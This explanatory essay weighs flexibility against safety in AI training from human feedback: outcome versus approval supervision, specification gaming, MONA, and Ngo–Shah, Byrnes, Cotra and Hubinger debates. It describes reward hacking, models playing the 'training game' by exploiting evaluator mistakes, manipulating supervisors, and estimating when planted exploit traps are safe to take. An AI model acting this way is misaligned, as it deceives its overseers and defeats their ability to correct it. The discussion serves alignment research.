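# Whether flexibility and safety trade off fundamentally in AI training from human feedback

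## What training on outcomes gains and what it risks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system to do something that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games and later applied it to language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

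A system trained on outcomes can find strategies that its trainers did not foresee or would not have understood in advance. Some of these are better than anything the trainers knew, and some score well while doing harm. Flexibility here means the system's freedom to find and use such strategies. Safety means the strength of the grounds for believing that training does not reward harmful behaviour, including harm that the people or models doing the scoring cannot detect. Researchers disagree about whether every gain in safety must reduce flexibility or whether better methods could avoid the tradeoff.

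### How training from human feedback works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They wanted to teach behaviours that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated hopping robot. In their set-up the robot moves about, at first at random, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model then learns to give every moment of behaviour a number, in such a way that the numbers predict the person's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those numbers over two clips, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

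P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A clip that leads by one point should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The robot tries actions, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to high predicted reward more likely. The three processes run side by side, so people keep judging the robot's newest behaviour. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

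Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest in their place. The measured reward, which training optimises, can therefore differ from the true reward, which is the value of the behaviour to the people who set the task. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the reward model had captured only part of what makes good play, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win them, which produced endless identical volleys.

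The language-model version adds imitation as a first step. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

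Developers seldom let the last step run free. A common form of the objective, for a trained model π and a base policy π₀ (the model as it behaved before reward training), is

maximise E[r̂(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r̂(x) is the reward model's score for an output x that π produces. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's probabilities away from those of the base policy, and β sets the price. A high β keeps the model close to ordinary behaviour, and a low one leaves more room both for discovery and for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. So a crude dial between flexibility and caution already sits inside the standard recipe.

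### Judging results and judging steps

An evaluator can judge a system's actions by their results or by whether the actions themselves made sense. In a 2022 piece for the research organisation Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun described these approaches as the ends of a spectrum. In the outcome-based approach, developers optimise the system end to end and supervise only its final results. In the process-based approach, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning step by step.

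In Stuhlmüller and Byun's example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from business returns, so it comes to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to recommend what looks good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined the proposal with all the help available. An adviser between the two might use a black-box prediction of long-term returns to choose among several proposals that look about equally good beforehand. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most practical systems to fall somewhere between the two extremes.

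People giving feedback in training may judge a result, as when they watch a robot land a backflip, or predict one, as when they rate medical advice without waiting to see whether the patient recovers. Predictive judgements like these are approval feedback. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed that agents might run entirely on such feedback, and he called them "approval-directed agents".

There are two main arguments for training on process rather than outcomes. The first is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on. A thirty-year forecast, for example, takes thirty years to score. Understanding the process can justify trust without a record of outcomes. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they trusted it to unfold because they understood its modules and deployment plan. The second argument is that an outcome measure is only a proxy, and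 a capable enough optimiser will eventually raise it by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded, however, that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that structured systems in computer vision and language processing have mostly lost to systems trained on results.

### Move 37 and the boat race

The best-known example of learning from outcomes comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate expert players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then trained a copy of that network further through self-play. No expert judged the copy's moves, and its only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80 per cent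 of its games against the original network.

The Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the program's move 37 in the second game. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, but Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go engine, would have played the same move after one other exchange. If AlphaGo's training had depended on experts rating each move in advance, move 37 would have scored badly.

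AlphaGo still relied partly on human play. In the version that Silver and colleagues described, the network trained to imitate people proposed the candidate moves, because it did this better than its outcome-trained copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. They guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. Outcome training mattered most in the network that judged positions. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, began from random play and became stronger still, so learning from people first was convenient but not necessary.

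The same freedom becomes a risk when the score is slightly wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players want to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

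Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place AlphaGo's move 37 and specification gaming on the same spectrum. In both, a capable search finds something its designers did not expect, and they welcome it only if they specified the task correctly. Krakovna and colleagues add that nobody has an objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. They also note that a weak learning algorithm may stay close to the intended behaviour because it cannot find the loophole. So when the specification is slightly wrong, better search can make the result worse.

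The bad case is usually called reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The paper distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward on its own, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. A chatbot does the first when it agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly. A bookkeeping agent would do the second if it changed the format of a monthly report in March so that it no longer showed a certain kind of loss, then took on that kind of loss in June. Neither act would earn a high reward without the other, and a reviewer who saw only the March change might well approve it.

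Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacking is harder to catch than single-step hacking because there are more sequences of actions than single actions to check, early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead into situations no human evaluator has seen. The boat's loop probably counts as multi-step by their definition, since steering into the lagoon earns nothing without the timing that follows, but it was still obvious to anyone who watched. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it. That remedy works only where the evaluator can see what is wrong. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues report, human feedback trained a simulated robot hand to hover between an object and the camera instead of grasping the object, because it seemed to be grasping it from the evaluator's angle.

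### Three plans

An example with invented numbers shows how the gain and the risk interact. Suppose training can reach only three plans. Each has a true value to the people who set the task, a score that an evaluator gives after observing the results, and an approval rating that the same evaluator gives beforehand, based on a description of the plan.

| Plan | True value | Outcome score | Advance approval |
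|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: novel and excellent | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| C: a cheat | −50 | 11 | 2 |

Outcome-based training selects C, whose score of 11 is the highest in its column, and the people who wanted the task done lose 50. Training on advance approval selects A. It avoids the cheat even though no one detected it, because C looked like a poor plan from the start. But it also passes over B, a good plan that, like AlphaGo's move 37, looked poor in advance.

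Outcome-based training selects B only if the evaluator recognizes that C is a cheat and lowers its score. Training on foresight would also select B if the evaluator understood B well enough to rate it above 6 beforehand, but the Go professionals show how hard that may be. Combining the two scores does not reliably select B. Adding them gives A 12 points, B 14 and C 13, so B wins, but C would win if its outcome score were 13 instead of 11.

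How much value the approval scheme gives up depends on how likely outcome training is to find the cheat. If outcome training finds C with probability p and otherwise settles on B, its expected true value is 10 − 60p, which exceeds plan A's 6 only if p is below 1 in 15. For a weak optimiser in a simple environment, with little chance of finding C, approval gives up 4 points for almost no benefit. As optimisation pressure grows, p can rise enough to make approval the better choice, even though the plans haven't changed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend against using their own approval-based method on today's systems for a similar reason. They judge the present downside risks to be limited, and they developed the method for systems far more capable than people.

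### Taxes and frontiers

The EA Forum defines an alignment tax as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Lost performance can be expressed as extra computation. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned one, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100 per cent. Leike thought that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also links a low tax to the chance that developers will adopt a technique. So a trade-off may matter a great deal in practice without being fundamental.

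*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. But a lower benchmark score need not mean that people get less of what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues' training lowered GPT-3's results on several public tests of question answering and translation, yet the contractors strongly preferred the trained model's answers. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed much of the drop and left the contractors' preferences intact. Leike notes that the tax can be negative, when alignment training raises benchmark scores. In the three-plan table, choosing A over C lowers the outcome score by 5 points and raises true value by 56 points, so it counts as a tax only if measured by outcome score.

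A Pareto frontier is the set of options where nobody can increase one good without reducing another. Farquhar and colleagues describe one between an agent's capability for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, draws a similar curve between capability and drift away from alignment. It treats points inside the curve as inefficient, because a developer there could have more of one good without losing any of the other, and it presents the curve under the heading of a fundamental trade-off. But a frontier slopes by definition, and almost any collection of methods would produce one when plotted, so the slope alone doesn't show that the trade-off is fundamental. The dispute depends on whether new methods can push the frontier outwards, and how far. An evaluator that could expose plan C would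 push it outwards, since it would offer B's value without the danger that now comes with looking for B.

### What "fundamental" could mean

People who say that flexibility and safety trade off fundamentally may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that restricting the search for strategies cannot raise the best attainable measured reward. This is true by definition, because the highest score in a subset of strategies cannot exceed the highest score in the full set. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method will "almost by definition" earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the claim concerns only the best attainable reward, and real training often falls well short of that. With 1,400 simulated comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better on a set of robotics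 tasks than agents trained directly on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. In the driving game Enduro, human evaluators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent that learned from them outperformed a standard one trained on the game's real score. An evaluator's foresight can therefore make good strategies easier to find, as well as ruling some out.

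The definition doesn't imply that restriction must lower the true reward, and in the table the restricted scheme ends with 6 and the unrestricted one with −50. Restriction would have to lower the true reward if measured and true reward always ranked strategies in the same order. Go comes close to this because the rules settle who has won, so limiting surprising moves only weakens play. Formal mathematics is similar because a computer can check each proof, and DeepMind adapted AlphaGo's methods to it in a system called AlphaProof. With evaluators this good, a developer can leave the search unrestricted and lose little safety, which is evidence against the view that the trade-off holds everywhere. Most work that people would like AI systems to do can't be evaluated this reliably.

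Researchers disagree about whether any attainable evaluator could remove the loss on difficult, open-ended tasks. Casper and colleagues come close to saying that none could. They divide the problems of human feedback into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which include people's poor judgment of hard tasks and models' ability to mislead them. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. However, Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if fully solving it would require something other than reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they describe the boundary between the two categories as soft. This leaves open whether another method could do better, perhaps one that gives human evaluators AI assistance, as research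 on scalable oversight aims to do. Farquhar and colleagues support that research but doubt it will be enough on its own, because they expect that people will eventually be unable to anticipate AI systems' plans and reliably detect their failures.

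## Arguments that safe feedback must cost capability

When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, he accepted that the design would limit their capability. He imagined a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, and its decisions can be no better than those of the less able of the two. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

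In return, Hugh gets milder failures. If he got bored and rated everything carelessly, Arthur would only do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a carelessly specified goal might instead pursue it against Hugh's interests and have reason to conceal the problem. Christiano also hoped to raise the ceiling over time by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together.

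Farquhar and colleagues revived the idea with their method, MONA. In an interview about it, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner of Google DeepMind whether such training could produce AI smarter than people. Several critics had already argued that it could not, or that any version that could would be no safer than training on outcomes.

### Ngo's dilemma

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that approval training sacrifices a great deal of capability for little safety. His target was myopic training, which reinforces each action only by its own immediate reward. Since later events never feed back into the agent's earlier choices, the immediate reward has to contain an estimate of the action's later effects. Ngo wrote this reward as M(s, a), the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. His case has five steps:

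1. A competitive agent must choose actions that lead to good results many steps later, so approval has to track those results.
2. The supervisor must predict the results, because approval comes before they happen.
3. If the supervisor predicts them well, the agent earns approval by doing whatever leads to results the supervisor values. This brings back the incentives of outcome-based training, including incentives to gain power or mislead the supervisor.
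4. If the supervisor cannot predict them, training cannot teach strategies that depend on them, and those include the novel strategies that make outcome-based training attractive.
5. Approval training is therefore either about as dangerous as outcome-based training or much less capable.

The second step introduces the handicap. If AlphaGo had learned from approval instead of from wins and losses, someone would first have had to understand the merits of its moves, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent sends an email. A supervisor using outcomes can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and the learning algorithm will assign some of the credit to the email, but one using approval has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea.

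The handicap varies with the task. Ngo acknowledged that any training for plans lasting decades needs some foresight. He also thought his objection applied less to systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. The objection applies most to agents whose actions have informative results within minutes or months.

The third step has some mathematics behind it. For every approval function M, there is an ordinary reward function R that makes the same behaviour optimal:

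R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount applied to the next step. Suppose the supervisor rates an action 8 and would rate the best next action 10, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent immediate reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. A far-sighted agent that takes the action and then acts optimally gets −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Every action's long-run value equals its approval rating, so the two kinds of training favour the same behaviour.

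A commenter pointed out that this equivalence holds for any approval function, including one that assigns ratings at random, and random behaviour does not usually amount to seeking power. The formula shows that approval can encode dangerous incentives, but whether a careful person's approval would do so depends on how that person decides on the ratings.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training. Ngo agreed that outcome-based and myopic training can produce different behaviour if it can. For example, in a ten-step task where honest work earns 1 point a step, an agent might spend the first three steps on otherwise useless preparations that let it make the fourth register 100 points. It would earn 106 points in total, against 10 for honest work, so outcome-based training would favour cheating. A supervisor who saw no purpose in the preparations would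 rate each of them 0, against 1 for honest work, so myopic training would never lead the agent to tamper with the fourth step. Ngo thought such tampering mattered little, because an agent would be unlikely to stumble on it during training.

An AI can more easily stumble on manipulating its supervisor, and Ngo thought approval offered no protection against this. He imagined an AI writing a bestselling novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI, with a supervisor rating each paragraph as it is written. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and predicting the propaganda in enough detail to judge its effect on sales may be enough to be swayed by it. The supervisor then rates the first paragraph a little higher, which reinforces the plan. A supervisor who could not predict such details also could not train an AI to build a rocket, because that requires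 approving particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them.

This part of the case rests on a guess that any forecast detailed enough to supervise engineering is also detailed enough to manipulate the evaluator making it. Ngo thought it unlikely that a forecast could be detailed enough for supervision but not for manipulation, but did not rule it out. People often assess material without coming to believe it, and an evaluator could work from a summary of the propaganda or ask someone else to read it. Those precautions might fail against a very persuasive AI, but the first two steps of the argument don't imply that they must.

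### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of this. He agreed that training on approval is a serious handicap if people can specify rewards correctly, and that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. An agent trained on approval that tracks long-term results does better if it reasons about those results, even though it receives no later reward.

Shah defended approval by arguing that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring result, while a small error in approval rarely does. Most simple rewards give a capable agent reason to acquire resources and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal. A supervisor would approve of such behaviour only if they thought it was right. In his example of the boat race, a person rating the boat's actions would not have approved of it going round in circles.

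Shah granted that a person giving rewards could probably have prevented the circling too, but thought that people are better at giving approval than rewards. Ngo disputed the claim that approval rarely encourages power-seeking. He described a supervisor who approves of actions according to how many berries the supervisor predicts they will help the agent collect. If the predictions are right, the agent learns the same power-seeking strategies as one rewarded for collecting berries. Ngo argued that most approval functions may be harmless, but that this is no advantage if the harmless ones do not produce the behaviour people want. Shah expected the supervisor to notice and disapprove if the agent tried to take over the world to collect berries.

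Small errors in approval are more likely to let a harmful plan through if they share a cause. If a plan has three steps and the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each, independent mistakes let the whole plan through one time in a thousand. If the mistakes all come from one false belief about where the plan leads, it gets through one time in ten, however many steps it has. Ngo's objection was essentially that errors in competent approval are of the second kind, because the rating of every step depends on a judgement about where the plan leads. Shah's claim is more plausible when the supervisor also has reasons for rejecting a step that do not depend on the expected result, such as a rule against deceiving colleagues.

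An example from Christiano shows that the rating scale can also make approval go wrong. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour scores higher, so a seemingly minor choice about the scale determines whether training rewards risking someone's life.

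The agent can also err when it predicts approval in unfamiliar situations. On Arbital, a site for essays on AI alignment, Christiano reported an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist in the field. A system that predicts human judgements might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity wrong, and kill its users. This could happen even if every rating in the training data were accurate, so Shah's point about small errors in feedback does not apply.

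Shah also replied that the overseer could be a person assisted by AI. In iterated amplification, a person works with copies of the current AI to supervise the next version. Debate between AI systems is another way to strengthen the overseer. The assisted overseer is slow and expensive, and training produces a faster agent that remains weaker than the overseer but could outperform any unaided human. The agent could also find strategies new to the overseer, provided the overseer would have found them with enough time. Shah conceded that if the agent became more capable than its overseer, myopic training would probably have little advantage.

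By the end, they roughly agreed on where they differed. Shah thought a capable overseer could approve of actions without estimating how good their consequences would be. He said people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and that most don't calculate the results before they reject killing one person to save five others with the organs. Ngo thought people judge largely by outcomes, and that an overseer would have to predict them on a difficult task. He had also been assuming an overseer smarter than the agent, so Shah's second reply did not settle the matter for him. Ngo said the answer depended on what happens inside amplification and that he needed to think about it more.

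They also discussed a compromise that Ngo called semi-myopia, in which the supervisor watches a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. This recovers some of the lost information. But if the early actions have manipulated the supervisor into liking the final result, the supervisor may approve of all of them. For a given supervisor, waiting longer increases both capability and the risk of manipulation. A better supervisor could wait just as long with less risk.

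### Auditors who cannot follow the project

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, examined a version of approval training that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The AI thinks in isolation, with no access to people or the live internet, and may do so for hours in ways nobody can read. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Auditors occasionally pause the process and judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Their judgement adjusts only the thinking that followed the previous step, so no training signal passes through events in the outside world. Between audits, the AI's proposals can go ahead automatically.

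Byrnes accepts that this solves one important problem. Without such a restriction, an AI might acquire a little money or influence improperly, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to do the same thing more boldly. But he thinks the alignment tax is "potentially infinite" for very capable systems, meaning that an AI trained this way might achieve nothing significant.

He begins by comparing the AI to a bored employee, who may not care about a project but knows that someone will read the email and that a performance review is coming. The AI in this scheme learns only to make its next proposal look good in an audit, so the project advances only if the auditors can tell which proposals help and which merely sound helpful.

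Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but auditors would need to know a lot about the design and metallurgy to tell. They would also have to recognise it as better than perhaps a million similar proposals. Byrnes suspects this could require them to redo much of the project.

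In another case, an AI working on a cheap laser sensor for cars proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI is unsure, and the auditors cannot see whether it is. They can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but the AI may know things they do not, or they may know things it does not. Training therefore favours requests for information that auditors expect to be useful, which may not be the information the AI needs.

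Byrnes's last case is an action that is good for reasons people cannot follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Christiano gave a similar example in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In it, an AI recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics that nobody understands. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently rule out a large class of things the AI could do.

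These cases call for different remedies. The main problem with the bolt is the cost of auditing. Auditors could reduce it by reading the project's records or getting help from another AI that had followed the work. If developers audited one project in twenty, even an audit that cost as much as a whole project would add only 5 per cent to total costs, although the AI would then have to learn from very few judgements. The problem with the laser standard is that auditors can't see whether the AI was uncertain. Byrnes says that sufficiently good interpretability, meaning tools for reading an AI's internal states, would let them check. The accelerator is the only case that more time and better records might never resolve, and it remains a problem only while the AI understands something that its overseer cannot.

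The size of the tax also depends on how the AI learns. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will resemble the human brain, in that it will build a model of the world, choose actions, and learn from reward which situations are promising. If most of its practical ability comes from reward, approval that doesn't reflect progress won't teach it how to make progress. Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal from human writing before reward training begins, including how people finish projects, so approval might only need to guide abilities they already have. Byrnes warned that his conclusion might not apply to language models, and he thought the tax could be zero or even negative for the AI systems of 2023.

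Dropping Byrnes's assumption also changes the safety argument. If an AI acquired nearly all its abilities by imitating human text, he would mostly accept that it would plan in recognisably human ways, though he doubted that imitation could produce the most transformative systems. He would also worry less about secret plans if the AI's hidden thinking before each proposal were limited, but he thought that this limit would stop it from doing much useful work.

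### Cotra's argument about cheaper fixes

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that the common fixes for the worst faults of outcome-based training would change which strategy earns the most reward but leave the AI's motive to maximise reward in place.

Cotra's argument explicitly assumes that companies keep trying to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback across many tasks is enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself, and that companies take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra adopted the first and third assumptions to work out what would happen without special efforts, and did not claim that they were true. In this scenario, a model comes to understand its own training, including the people who score it. Those people make systematic mistakes, so complete honesty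 does not earn the highest score. The model scores higher by behaving well where people can check and exploiting their mistakes elsewhere, which Cotra calls "playing the training game."

In the accompanying *Appendices*, also published by Cold Takes, Cotra considers possible fixes, including better-informed evaluators. Developers could have the model answer questions from people who think the Earth is flat while people who know better score its honesty. This would discourage it from telling flat-earthers what they want to hear. But the model could learn to exploit the mistakes of even the best-informed evaluators available. Cotra compares this to the medieval Catholic Church training an AI with the finest scholars of its day.

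Requiring the model to justify its actions works well in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but less well in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument can easily be wrong. More varied training would make it harder for the model to predict who was judging it, though some forms of flattery probably work on nearly everyone. Training on varied problems might also make the model better at planning how to get reward.

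Developers could also set traps, giving the model apparent chances to hack its own scores and punishing it for taking them. Cotra agrees that this would prevent some bad behaviour. Suppose the model gains 1 point if an exploit is real and loses 20 if it is a trap. A model that maximises its expected score will refrain whenever it estimates the chance of a trap to be above 1 in 21. The deterrent fails when the model finds an exploit using information that it confidently predicts no person has, since nobody could have planted that exploit. Punishing misconduct after an investigation has a similar weakness, because the model may learn to maximise the score it has after all investigations are over.

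Cotra argues that closing these gaps requires people either to keep up with everything the model learns or to read its intentions from its internal workings. The first option could limit capability directly. An AI may need far fewer resources to acquire knowledge than to explain it to people, in which case companies would be under pressure to skip the explanation.

The least certain step is the one from reward to motive. Training favours behaviour that scores well, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. Cotra considers whether honesty is simpler than deception, whether good habits learned early will last, and whether neural networks generalise better than theory predicts. Cotra doubts that the first two would survive consistent rewards for deception, and sees the third mostly as evidence that networks are good at getting high scores. These are judgements about which effects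 are stronger, and Cotra thought the models of 2022 were too limited to test them well. One result that would have changed Cotra's mind is researchers repeatedly and correctly predicting that a model will learn something other than what its reward favours, such as approaching purple objects when rewarded for approaching red ones.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it does not show that flexibility and safety trade off fundamentally. Cotra's scenario excludes any supervision that reliably keeps pace with the model, because there was no strong evidence that anyone could build it. The appendices also list rewarding honest procedures instead of good results as a measure that might help. The argument shows why easy fixes to outcome-based training may fail, but leaves open how much capability a better method would sacrifice.

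### Can a powerful objective be short-sighted?

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed separating what an AI reasons about from what it is trying to achieve. The AI could reason about the distant future when that helped it choose its next action, but its objective would concern only that action, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for later gain.

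His main example was an AI that tries to give the answer an idealised group of people would give. In this group, known as HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way. HCH might draw up a plan lasting many years, and the AI would have to work through that plan to imitate HCH. The AI's own objective would still be only to give the same answer as HCH.

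Yudkowsky doubted that this separation would help with the tasks that mattered most. Designing an advanced nanotechnology system, for example, means producing something with coherent effects over hours and days, so the work as a whole requires looking ahead, whatever the individual parts of the AI are like. Another participant, TekhneMakre, described this as a conservation law: if an AI's plans bring about specifically chosen distant results, the AI must have reasoned about distant results. Yudkowsky endorsed that wording. Alex Turner later gave a reason to believe it. A plan that always gets someone to the shop has to change depending on which road is closed, and an ambitious plan has to deal with many more obstacles.

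Hubinger agreed with the law but did not think it contradicted him, because he was restricting the AI's objective, not its reasoning. A participant called dxu, speaking for a model of Yudkowsky's views, argued that an AI that accurately imitates a powerful process will reproduce any deception in it, while an AI that imitates it poorly will lose the abilities that made the process useful. Hubinger replied that developers should choose a process that is not deceptive. They would need an imitation only because HCH is far too slow to run directly. He acknowledged that HCH was probably not capable enough for the hardest tasks but thought more powerful objectives of the same short-sighted kind were available.

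Yudkowsky objected on more practical grounds. He expected that accurate imitations of people, able to do the work of a large group, would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect imitations would come sooner and become lethal when people scaled them up. Hubinger accepted this as a criticism of simple imitation training, which might produce an AI that behaves like its target while pursuing a different goal. Ngo similarly asked why an AI that must do long-term planning to imitate HCH would learn the goal of imitation instead of HCH's own long-term goals.

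Hubinger answered that, besides imitation training, developers would need to check early in training that a model had the right kind of objective, and then train it further without losing that property. He guessed that the checking would be the hardest part. To show that suitable agents could exist, he pointed to LCDT, a decision theory under which an agent assumes its actions cannot influence other agents. Joe Collman, another participant, thought LCDT removed the dangerous incentives but expected it to leave the agent too broken to be useful. The discussion did not settle whether any objective could avoid both problems.

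The conservation law is plausible for any AI system, however capable its evaluator. It counts strongly against the hope of building a powerful AI that never thinks about the future, but much less against approval training, which aims to avoid rewarding harmful behaviour. This is because an AI can predict what a plan will do without ever having been rewarded for doing harm.

The AI may still develop long-term goals. Byrnes expects this under approval training because auditors' approval depends partly on what they expect to happen later, so an AI that cares about the same later events may do well in audits. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, the single run of a task over which they are scored. He also asks whether developers need to train for long-term goals at all.

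### Is checking easier than generating?

One response to these arguments is that evaluators only have to recognise good plans, not invent them. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could never have found. If the same is true of other work, a supervisor could approve strategies well beyond what she could invent, as long as the AI explained them. This is a good answer to any version of Ngo's fourth step that requires the supervisor to think of the strategy first. It also raises the ceiling that Christiano described, because Arthur is limited by Hugh's ability to judge plans rather than to invent them.

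The finished result is often the easiest thing to check. Anyone who knows the rules can see who has won a game of Go, but judging a mid-game move takes nearly as much skill as choosing one. An evaluator who approves actions in advance has to make the harder judgement. The difference disappears when a plan comes with a short proof that it will work, but few business plans or airplane designs come with one.

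Checks must also be accurate enough to remain reliable when an AI searches through many proposals. If an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad proposal in 10,000, and an AI searches through a million bad proposals and one excellent one, about 100 bad proposals will pass. Even if the excellent one passes too, a proposal picked at random from those accepted has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the excellent one. This is the problem behind Byrnes's airplane bolt example, and a check that takes less effort does not help with it unless it is also more reliable.

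Most of the premises in these arguments describe an evaluator who knows or understands less than the AI. This is true of the missing context, the hidden uncertainty, the incomprehensible physics and the exploits that only the AI can recognise. But every evaluator who judges an action before seeing its results is limited, because some facts come to light only when someone acts. No supervisor can rate a new drug using the results of a trial that has not happened. A good supervisor can still approve the trial and use its results to judge the next decision, so this limitation may slow learning without permanently ruling out good strategies.

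Knowledge that the AI cannot explain is a harder problem. Christiano observed that an action may work reliably for reasons that are very difficult to discover, and suspected that intelligent human behaviour depends heavily on such regularities. An overseer who rejects these actions gives up their benefits, but one who accepts them because similar actions have worked before is again relying on outcomes, and may miss a harm that the outcomes do not reveal. Christiano hoped to solve this with an overseer that knows everything the agent has learned, including patterns that the agent absorbed from its training data and cannot put into words. He thought that such an overseer could cost ten times as much to run as the agent and still be affordable, if developers consulted it less than a tenth as often. He did not know whether there was any general way to build one.

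## Theorems on optimising an imperfect reward

The arguments about approval training depend on guesses about what overseers can predict and understand. Other research leaves overseers out and studies a simpler situation in which a system maximises one quantity while people care about another. This simplification makes proofs possible, but the relevance of each proof depends on how realistic its assumptions are about the relationship between the two quantities.

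### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

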